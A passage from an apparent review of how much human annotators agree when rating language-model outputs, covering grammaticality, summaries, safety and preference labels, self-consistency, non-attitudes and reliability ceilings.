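This is good evidence that English speakers share a standard. However, it comes from many people's pooled answers, and two annotators can easily differ over a sentence even when the pool has a clear majority. Some of the contrasts are also very faint. According to FORRT's replication record, Mahowald and colleagues successfully replicated that study in 2016 but found effects ranging from very large to small or nonexistent.

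Juzek and Häussler objected in 2020 that it is not enough to test linguists' judgements on matched pairs of sentences, where people only say which is better. When they looked beyond matched pairs, they found many cases where linguists and the crowd disagreed. Linguists writing in *Linguistic Inquiry* also often choose sentences for their theoretical interest, so ordinary prose should cause fewer disputes. In *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)* (2025), judgements of grammaticality and acceptability matched in about 83% of cases, and many sentences were somewhere in between.

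Even when the rules of grammar are clear, a grammatical sentence can sound wrong. "The report the panel the minister chose wrote was long" is grammatical. It means that the minister chose a panel, the panel wrote a report, and the report was long. Many readers would still call it bad English. An annotator who checks the structure will pass it, while one who goes by ear will probably mark an error.

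*Measuring Gradience in Speakers’ Grammaticality Judgements*, by Lau, Clark and Lappin, tested whether people treat grammaticality as a yes-or-no property or as a matter of degree. Its test sentences resemble model outputs, since they came from running sentences from a large collection of British English through machine translation, which produced a wide variety of natural-looking mistakes. Large crowdsourced experiments in their later paper, *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, showed that degrees of acceptability are pervasive. A yes-or-no question about grammar therefore makes annotators choose a cut-off, so two people can hear the same slight oddness in a sentence and still give opposite labels.

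Whether an annotator judges a sentence grammatical also depends on which variety of English they have in mind. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) studied African American Language, a rule-governed variety in which "He be driving" is a regular construction. By the textbook rules of mainstream English, it would be a mistake. Guidelines can remove this source of disagreement by naming the variety.

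Annotators can disagree even on simple fluency ratings if they don't read properly. When researchers asked crowdworkers to rate passages from two versions of a story-writing model, Fleiss' kappa for fluency was only 0.17 for one version and 0.11 for the other. The timing of the submissions suggested that most workers had skipped the long story that led up to each passage. When the researchers repeated the task with the passage alone, kappa for fluency rose to 0.46 and 0.33, so the low initial agreement reflected inattention more than the difficulty of judging fluency. In this shorter task, workers agreed less about likability than about fluency, with kappa for likability at only 0.12 and 0.16.

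Some grammatical errors are objective, while others are a matter of degree. Current models rarely make objective errors such as "the cat are", so the possible errors left for annotators to disagree about are mostly the less certain ones. Agreement on grammar could therefore fall as models improve, even if annotators are just as careful.

### The same annotators on other qualities

In most recent studies where one group judged several qualities, agreement was higher on the checkable ones. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), annotators rated meeting summaries on seven qualities. Krippendorff's alpha was highest for factuality, at 0.839, and lowest for whether the summary suited the reader's level of knowledge, at 0.681. The gap is modest, and all seven values are fairly high.

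*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for summaries of product reviews. Agreement was highest for faithfulness, which annotators could check against the product information, and for whether the summary covered the product's main aspects. Agreement was lower for coherence in the first round, when overall alpha was 0.70. Overall alpha rose to 0.86 in the second round, and more detailed guidelines helped annotators agree on relevance in particular. This suggests that agreement differs between qualities partly because researchers have defined some qualities better than others.

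A related approach is to replace a broad judgement with many small checks. For *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), annotators checked whether a summary contained particular facts, one at a time, instead of scoring its content as a whole. Alpha was about 0.75, which the paper compares with 0.49 for *SummEval*'s crowdworkers. The comparison is rough because the summaries and annotators were different, but annotators evidently agree much more easily on which content a summary includes once somebody else has listed the facts that matter.

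Deas and colleagues found the widest gap in agreement. They asked three native speakers of African American Language, all of whom had studied linguistics, to judge texts from the web. Kappa was 0.747 for whether a text contained identifiable features of the language, 0.188 for whether it was appropriate for a language model to produce, and −0.021, slightly worse than chance, for whether it was stereotypical or harmful. The texts were training data, not model outputs, and the annotators answered the last two questions only for texts that had passed earlier ones. Still, despite sharing a native language and a background in linguistics, the annotators agreed on the linguistic features but had almost no common view of what was acceptable.

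Agreement was more mixed in *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested Korean-speaking assistants for cars and had three annotators judge each response. Korean verb endings mark the level of politeness, so whether a response uses the right level is largely a matter of grammar. Fleiss' kappa was 0.95 for the informal level, 0.80 for the polite one and 0.65 for the formal one. It was also high, at 0.82, for whether the assistant handled a harmful request properly, but only 0.33 for whether it asked for clarification when it should have. For conciseness, which annotators scored on a three-point scale, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.27.

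Annotators agreed less than this pattern would suggest on whether the assistant had remembered what the user said earlier (kappa 0.44) and whether it had diagnosed a fault in line with the car's manual (0.43). Both can be checked against a text, yet agreement was lower than the 0.54 for whether the assistant made useful suggestions, which sounds more subjective. Each of these qualities was rated on only 40 responses, so the order could easily change. But a check that takes a lot of work, such as reading a long exchange or a manual, may do little to improve agreement. Factuality can also take a lot of work to check, and in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* it had the lowest agreement of any error type, at 0.64, while refusals had the highest, at 0.94.

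After a first round of 1,908 judgements, Jeong and colleagues traced 696 disputed ones mainly to unclear definitions. They excluded the affected samples and rewrote the guidelines, so the published figures measure agreement only on the remaining questions.

### Translation, headlines and paraphrase

*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison between tasks. Two annotators scored each of 8,617 texts from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities for every task: informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. Agreement was highest for headlines (0.89) and translation (0.87), followed by two question-answering datasets (0.86 and 0.84), summaries (0.78) and paraphrases (0.73).

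Alam and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing came last partly because it is more subjective. A good paraphrase has to keep the meaning and change the form, and people differ on how much change is too much. This explanation is plausible but difficult to confirm with the coefficient they used, r_wg, which compares the variation between annotators with the largest variation the scale allows. It does not account for how often annotators would match by chance, given the scores they tend to use, so two people who gave 4s and 5s at random would get an r_wg above 0.9.

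Tasks with high average scores therefore have an advantage in agreement. Headlines averaged 4.41 and paraphrases 3.84, and ranking the tasks by agreement gives roughly the same order as ranking them by average score. The texts differed in other ways too. The paraphrases were all of English scientific writing, whereas the headlines were in Assamese, Bengali, English and Hindi, with different annotators for each language.

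Comparisons within a task avoid most of these problems, and they do show higher agreement on the quality that is easier to check. For summaries, clarity and faithfulness had nearly the same average score, 4.15 and 4.21, but agreement was 0.68 for clarity and 0.82 for faithfulness. For paraphrases, faithfulness had the lowest average score of the four qualities and the highest agreement, so high scores can't explain that agreement. Clarity in this study included grammar, structure and concision, so raters again agreed less on a quality that is partly about grammar than on one about facts.

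### Safety and dialogue

Annotators often agree about safety, even though it involves values. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), pairs of native speakers judged how models responded to openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Depending on the language, they disagreed on 2.5–4.7% of the labels for harmful content and on 3.1–9.6% of those for helpfulness and comprehension.

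The paper attributes the difference to the greater subjectivity of helpfulness and comprehension. But raters counted a response as helpful if it engaged substantively with the request, even if the result was harmful. That leaves much less room for taste than the usual question of which response a user would prefer. The requests were also openly harmful in purpose, so Khurana and colleagues' observation that people reach consensus on severe cases of hate speech probably applies here, and borderline requests would be a harder test of agreement.

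Agreement can depend heavily on how a category is worded. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, asked annotators to mark problems in 600 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Annotators gave the same answer more than 95% of the time on whether the chatbot had said something unsafe or factually false, but about 74% of the time on whether it had been repetitive. A reader can find repeated words, but the definition counted repetition only if it was unnecessary and added no value, and both conditions depend on the reader's judgment.

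These percentages are also not corrected for chance agreement, so some of the gap between 95% and 74% may arise only because repetition was more common.

### Code and science

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators agreed about as much on general requests as on code and science. Code and science ought to produce high agreement, because a program either runs or fails and many scientific claims have a known answer. The paper collected preferences on more than 40,000 pairs of responses, using annotators with relevant degrees for science and software engineering experience for code. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.897 for code, 0.894 for science and related subjects, 0.896 for general requests, and 0.857 for requests in languages other than English.

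The team calculated these figures, which suggest that the subject makes no difference, after filtering out some of the disagreement. Three to five annotators rated each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three closest answers and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Suppose five annotators answer −3, −3, −2, 3 and 3. Two of them strongly prefer the second response, but only the first three answers stay in the dataset, and those agree almost perfectly.

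*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) measured how this kind of filtering affects agreement. Kappa for the raw preferences was 0.489. Keeping the three closest answers and dropping the most divided pairs raised it to 0.843, and also removing pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. Filtering that raises kappa by about 0.35 or more can hide large differences between subject areas, so we cannot tell from the filtered figures whether people agree more about code than about everyday requests. The raw preferences for each subject area would be far more informative.

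Besides checking whether the code worked, the annotators had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style, which are partly matters of taste. The lower figure for other languages is also hard to explain, because a different company supplied those annotators and they more often chose a slight preference, which narrows the spread of the labels and tends to lower kappa.

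### Reading the figures together

The table below puts the main results side by side, with the highest and lowest values that are most useful for comparison.

| Source | What annotators judged | Coefficient | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan | News summaries, expert scores after review | Reliability of one annotator | Consistency: 0.90 | Relevance: 0.45 |
| Wang, Dong and colleagues | Chatbot responses, before filtering | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Correctness: 0.47 | Coherence: 0.17 |
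| *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* | Meeting summaries | Krippendorff's alpha | Factuality: 0.84 | Fit to reader's knowledge: 0.68 |
| Deas and colleagues | Web texts | Kappa | Language features: 0.75 | Stereotyping: −0.02 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Car assistants' responses | Fleiss' kappa | Informal speech level: 0.95 | Asking for clarification: 0.33 |
| Alam and colleagues | Five writing tasks | r_wg | Headlines: 0.89 | Paraphrases: 0.73 |
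| Mendonça and colleagues | Chatbot conversations | Percentage agreement | Unsafe or false content: over 95% | Repetition: about 74% |
| Wang, Zeng and colleagues | Pairs of responses, after filtering | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Code: 0.90 | Other languages: 0.86 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, and even those can mislead when one set of labels is much more lopsided than the other. The 0.73 for paraphrases can't be compared with the 0.47 for correctness because r_wg and weighted kappa measure disagreement against different baselines. Rows that use the same coefficient aren't comparable either. Correctness scores 0.47 and code 0.90 at least partly because a team had filtered the code labels but not the correctness labels.

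## Why annotators disagree with one another and with themselves

An agreement coefficient measures how much labels differ, but not why. Careless reading, a vague question and a real difference in taste can all produce the same coefficient. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They identified five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. These can look identical in a table of labels but often need different remedies. To tell them apart, researchers have to read the disputed items or go back to the same annotators.

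### What divides people over two responses

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where about 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively, had diverging preferences. They read 100 randomly chosen pairs with diverging preferences from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign several to the same pair.

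| Class | Cause | Example of a request that divided annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | Pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | Is a gold or silver necklace a better gift? | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Compare two regional styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
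| Style | Complexity | What does "Schrödinger's cat" mean? | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | A sum in garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | A loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
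| Errors | False or broken output | A question about an algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. The two answers about the necklace, for example, had 356 and 53 words. Earlier research found that annotators favour longer responses on average, but individual annotators often disagree about how much detail is enough. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

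Annotators with identical tastes can still disagree when a request is unclear. In the database example, one response described itself as a server in ordinary English, and the other imitated a server's command prompt. Two annotators could prefer different responses because they understood the request differently. Their disagreement is subjective only because they can't ask the user, who could resolve it in one sentence.

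The frequencies also depend on which requests a dataset contains. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to test harmlessness, so its annotators saw many refusals. Annotators with different backgrounds may be especially likely to disagree about these. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, notes that people's beliefs and identities can shape what they find offensive.

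The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, not mistakes by annotators. One annotator may miss a false claim that the other notices. If the annotator who missed it would change the label after a second look, that label is an annotator error. Alternatively, both may notice the claim but disagree about how much accuracy matters. The 14% and 24% figures combine these cases, so they are not estimates of how often annotators were careless.

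The figures are also rough. All but one of the percentages are even numbers, which suggests that they come from the 50 pairs per dataset. On that basis, the 95% interval for verbosity in MultiPref would run from about 25% to 51%, and the difference between 14% and 24% for errors could easily be due to chance. The three coders also disagreed fairly often about the causes of annotators' disagreements. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

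The main limitation is that the coders inferred the causes of disagreement from the text. Almost any two responses differ in length or layout, so a coder can nearly always find a plausible reason why annotators disagreed. To show that annotators have different tastes, researchers would also need to know whether each annotator would make the same choice again.

### The same person on another day

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the error in a label into three parts:

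ε_ijt = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here i is the annotator, j the item and t the occasion. β_j is the difficulty of the item. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is difficult because either the bird or the cage could be the one that talks. ρ_i is a stable tendency of the annotator, such as strictness, and σ_ijt is noise that varies between sessions. Taste would need another term that depends on both the annotator and the item, because an annotator who likes brevity will rate short responses higher and long ones lower. If the same annotator labels the same item twice, only σ can differ, so researchers can use repeated labels to separate lasting differences between annotators from temporary ones.

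Researchers rarely have the same annotators label the same items twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. The team then had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. The workers judged whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether a word referred to anything ("it" refers to something in "I dropped it" but not in "it is raining").

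| Task | Agreement with other people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Reference | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People changed about 26% of their own labels between two sessions, while two different people disagreed on about 33%. A single person's inconsistency was therefore roughly three-quarters as large as the disagreement between people. Every person's agreement with themselves was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless annotators don't explain the result. However, the team had chosen texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on, and people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones.

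Lasting differences between people should appear as a gap between the two columns. The gap was 14 points for entailment but only about 6 for offensive language, even though researchers usually treat offence as more subjective. With 50 texts per task, this is weak evidence about the tasks in general, but it is a reason not to assume in advance which disagreements come from personal values.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to diagnose individual items by measuring both whether annotators agree with one another and whether they agree with themselves. If annotators agree with themselves but not with others, the item is probably subjective. If they agree with neither, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators did poor work. To test this, two experts labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Kappa between the experts ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the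 four tasks, and their final labels did not predict either kind of agreement. The scheme might still work, since the experts' labels were a poor standard to test it against.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar test on model responses. Its participants compared responses to requests from their own ChatGPT histories, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 choices in total without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight, but with only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, the difference could be chance. Some of the changes may also have been moves to "about the same" instead of reversals.

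This kind of wavering can make annotators disagree even when they share the same preferences. Suppose four annotators prefer the same response in each pair, but each randomly picks the other one 15% of the time. Each would repeat a choice about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), like the people with strong preferences in the retest. But at least one of the four would disagree with the others on about 48% of pairs (1 − 0.85⁴ − 0.15⁴), which is more than the 39% of MultiPref pairs with diverging preferences.

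The retest was too small, and its material too different, to show that the MultiPref disagreements are mostly noise. But Zhang and colleagues' evidence can't rule out that much of the disagreement comes from annotators changing their own answers. Their best evidence of lasting differences in taste is the pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Asking the same people again would help show whether even those preferences last.

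Annotators who reconsider a score may change it only slightly. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were from 1 to 5, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The average changes were 0.33, 0.25 and 0.21 points, which means that every change was by a single point. Changes this small matter less to anyone who only needs the scores, but when researchers derive preferences by subtracting one score from another, as with HelpSteer2, a single point can turn a tie into a preference.

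### Labels without a preference behind them

Some labels may be unstable because the annotator never had a preference. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their earlier answers, which suggested that many had no settled view. People may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators do the same, especially when the question is abstract, unfamiliar or about values.

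Researchers checked how consistently individual people rated similar items in two datasets with scores up to 100. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are. The researchers paired similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

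The PluriHarms figure is too high as an estimate of inconsistency, because some of the prompts were similar but not equivalent. Two prompts, for instance, asked for a story about children abusing a cat, but one was much more graphic and deserved a higher harm score. On the three pairs of prompts that the team judged to be equivalent, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

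The team then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind of response | What the label reflects | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one annotator | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever seems relevant | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
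| Measurement artifact | A failure of the rating process, such as not reading properly | A response that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | Agreement with a remark about people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85 | 1 |

A constructed preference still contains some information. The answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have cared about both qualities but thought of only one each time. In the greeting example, it is hard to imagine any view that would justify both 10 and 100.

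The figures of 57% non-attitudes and 2% genuine preferences describe only these 44 cases, not preference labels in general. The team selected the cases because the scores were inconsistent, so everyone who gave a response similar scores both times is missing. The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgement. They generally called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference, and all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other small talk went into that category. The team treats this link between content and category as support for its scheme, but the sorting method partly produced the link.

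The annotator who rated the greeting may have been careless, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that carelessness explains the overall pattern, because annotators who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen out inconsistent people in advance.

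Removing inconsistent annotators can make the remaining group stricter. In PluriHarms, annotators with below-average inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. Part of the link could come from the scale itself, since someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent by 15 points, however carelessly they choose. If more people score near the top of the scale than near the bottom, filtering for consistency will tend to keep harsh raters whether or not they are careful.

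### Different readings of the same word

Annotators can each be consistent and still disagree with one another because they interpret the rating criterion differently. Suppose a user has failed an exam and asks what to do. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks the response that lists the options for a retake. Another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and picks the sympathetic response. Each would make the same choice a month later, and they would disagree on every similar pair of responses.

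Ghafouri and colleagues call this problem measurement non-invariance: the same question measures different things in different people. Repeating the question can't expose it, because each annotator's interpretation is stable. Under Abercrombie and colleagues' scheme, the exam example would look like a subjective disagreement, since each person is consistent but the two disagree. But they might agree completely if they rated information and sympathy separately. Researchers can find such cases by interviewing annotators about what they took the word to mean, or by testing whether groups that otherwise rate alike differ on some items.

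The size of a disagreement can also hint at its cause. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes blurred boundaries between neighbouring categories from confusion between distant ones. Two annotators who often split between 2 and 3 on a scale may be judging the same property but place the boundary between scores differently. If one gives a 1 where the other gives a 5, they are more likely to be judging different properties.

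### Mistakes that annotators share

Disagreement at least alerts researchers to a possible problem. Harvey and colleagues warn that when all the annotators misinterpret a concept in the same way, agreement is high and the problem stays hidden.

For the 2023 paper *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, researchers gave five language models hidden instructions that changed the tone of their answers. One asked for cautious and uncertain answers, another for authoritative and persuasive ones, and two more varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions then marked errors in 1,500 outputs. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the share of responses with factual errors, excluding refusals.

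| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most, even though their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers also missed many cases of a response misrepresenting the user's request, marking this in 2.6% of assertive responses, while the researchers marked it in 19.3%. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which may be why they contained fewer real errors.

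The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 responses for each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two responses. Chance would not easily produce the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%, however. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis and acknowledged that their labels were not strictly unbiased. The models are long outdated, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the experiment mainly tested the readers.

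High agreement would not have revealed this bias. Two people who each flag a random 2% of responses will still agree on about 96% of all responses. So when errors are uncommon, annotators who miss more of them can agree more often.

An annotator's general impression of a response can also affect labels that are supposed to be separate. As a check, the researchers showed crowdworkers some responses written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The *SummEval* crowdworkers' shared reactions to each article suggest that the problem extends well beyond assertive wording.

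Experts can share biases too. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, compared how medical experts and crowdworkers labelled the relation that a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence stated only that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. Experts labelled the relation as "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease. The crowdworkers read the sentence more literally and did not mark a relation, which was the better answer because the sentence did not say that one caused the other.

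### Noise or information

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement as noise and removed it by averaging scores or taking a majority vote. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski doubts that this works for emotion labels. If two people think a statement expresses approval and a third thinks it expresses gratitude, the third hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Averaging can work very well when there is a real value to estimate. Kucharski recalls a livestock competition where people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198, because guesses that were too high offset those that were too low.

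Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement is a signal. When they asked people about the sentence "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications of typhus", everyone agreed that it expressed a treatment relation. People disagreed about a sentence saying that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used in World War II to control the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer from it that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence does not clearly express this. The disagreement was evidence that the sentence is a poor example of the relation, which a majority vote would have hidden. They also objected to resolving such cases with ever more detailed guidelines, which in their view raise agreement by forcing annotators to make choices they may not believe.

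Even Aroyo and Welty do not treat every disagreement as informative. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that workers aren't penalised for being given a difficult batch, and then screen out workers who consistently differ from the crowd and have no like-minded peers. This is sensible, but it can't reliably distinguish a careless worker from the only person in the group with an unusual but legitimate view.

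Their broader theory, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and most closely related to consensus, is harder to defend. The assertiveness experiment shows the danger of this view, because if consensus settled what was true, the crowdworkers would have been right about the assertive responses and the false claims in them would not have been errors. The argument for preserving disagreement is much stronger for helpfulness or ambiguous sentences than for facts somebody can look up.

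According to Plank, a majority vote makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. It makes less sense for deciding whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no when someone has asked if everything is OK. Some researchers want to delete items with low agreement instead, but Plank argues that this wastes data and can make models perform worse. Plank also acknowledges that researchers have largely overlooked the problem of separating errors from real variation.

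*What Majority Labels Hide* argues that noise alone cannot explain why disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings. Persistence alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if every annotator makes a random mistake 20% of the time, about 20% of the labels will be wrong whether there are five labels or 500. The evidence would be more convincing if annotators returned to the same minority answer or could give a good reason for it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected such reasons, and most of their annotators' labels held up when checked again.

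Ghafouri and colleagues consider several replies from supporters of aggregation. The strongest is that statisticians can already handle more than simple random error by adding terms for each annotator and item to the Bradley–Terry rule, which reduces the influence of strict annotators and confusing items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are useful but argue that people still need to understand the labels. A rating with no preference behind it should have little or no weight, but if a rating depends on wording, the question may need to be improved.

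Supporters also argue that small inconsistencies cancel out over many labels. This is true of independent errors, but if most annotators trust confident writing, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of a biased answer. Their case is stronger for weak preferences. If someone picks response A 75% of the time, a developer can reasonably treat that as a mild preference for A and train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right approach, provided the variation comes from legitimate considerations and not from the order or wording of the question.

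Some disagreement may come from asking annotators to pick one winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants judge whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. They give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, then formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people who judged them. Keeping only the most popular response to these prompts would therefore hide others that also had majority support.

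Chua and colleagues found that 79% of prompts had two or more responses with majority support. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have met this standard. The 79% figure is therefore no evidence that people shared particular perspectives, although Chua and colleagues treat it as evidence of several valid cultural or historical ones. The high acceptance rate is still useful to know because it suggests that people who choose different winners may both be happy with either response.

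Anyone who wants to preserve disagreement needs enough labels per item to detect it. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers in their medical task stabilized at about 15 to 20 people per sentence, whereas MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. If 80% of people prefer one response and 20% the other, four randomly chosen annotators will all agree about 41% of the time, usually on the majority's choice.

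Another approach is to model each annotator separately. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) groups this under perspectivism, a family of methods that keep individual labels instead of merging them. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect and analyse these labels, and in the strong form they also use them to train and evaluate models. The paper notes that models of individual annotators have outperformed models trained on merged labels, but that each annotator usually supplies few labels to learn from. Having annotators label the same items again would help show which differences between them persist, but would leave less of the budget for new items.

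## How disagreement limits the quality of a dataset

Developers collect labels to learn about responses, but each label also depends on who gave it and on which day. The share of the variation in labels that comes from the responses determines how many annotators are needed for a reliable average. It also determines the ceiling, the best score a perfect predictor could reach against the labels.

### Splitting the variation in a rating

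Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, use a standard model in which the rating that annotator j gives to item i has two parts:

y_ij = τ_i + ε_ij

τ_i is the average score that the item would get from an unlimited number of similar annotators. ε_ij is everything else, including the annotator's strictness, their personal taste and noise from the occasion. If τ varies between items with variance σ_τ² and the rest has variance σ_ε², the reliability of one annotator's ratings is the share of the variance that comes from the items:

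R_1 = σ_τ² / (σ_τ² + σ_ε²)

Averaging over k annotators leaves the item part unchanged and divides the rest by k, as long as the annotators' errors are independent:

R_k = σ_τ² / (σ_τ² + σ_ε²/k) = kR_1 / (1 + (k − 1)R_1)

This gives the Spearman–Brown formula and also the ceiling on how well a predictor can correlate with the average ratings. A perfect predictor would give the true score τ_i for every item, and its correlation with the averages would be √R_k, where R_k is the reliability of the average of k ratings. This is below 1 because the averages still contain noise. The averages from two separate panels of k annotators would correlate at only R_k, because both contain noise.

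The experts who scored the *SummEval* summaries had a single-rater reliability of about 0.45 for relevance and 0.90 for consistency, which lead to very different requirements:

| | Relevance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one expert | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Reliability of the average of three experts | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Ceiling with three experts | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Experts needed for a reliability of 0.90 | 11 | 1 |

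Solving the formula for k gives the last row. For relevance, k = (0.90 × 0.55) / (0.45 × 0.10) = 11. A developer who wants equally reliable scores for both qualities therefore needs eleven times as many relevance ratings. These experts had seen one another's scores, so a developer using independent experts would probably need even more.

The ceiling is usually far above what one person achieves. In Narayanan's analysis, an expert's relevance scores correlated at 0.595 on average with the mean of the other two experts, compared with a ceiling of 0.84 for the panel. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports an even wider gap in scores from 80 trained raters of second-language speech. One rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.371, but averaging all 80 raised it to about 0.98, with a ceiling of 0.99. A typical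 rater correlated at about 0.62 with the consensus, so a model that reached 0.80 would match the consensus better than a typical trained rater does and still be well below the ceiling.

### When some items divide people more than others

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every item has the same amount of noise and the same number of ratings. Real datasets often break both assumptions. Annotators may give nearly identical scores to an answer about a president and anything from 1 to 5 to a poem about a goldfish. Cumlin (2026), in *RHO-PERFECT*, proposed an estimate of the ceiling, called ρ-Perfect, that allows for this. The derivation has four steps:

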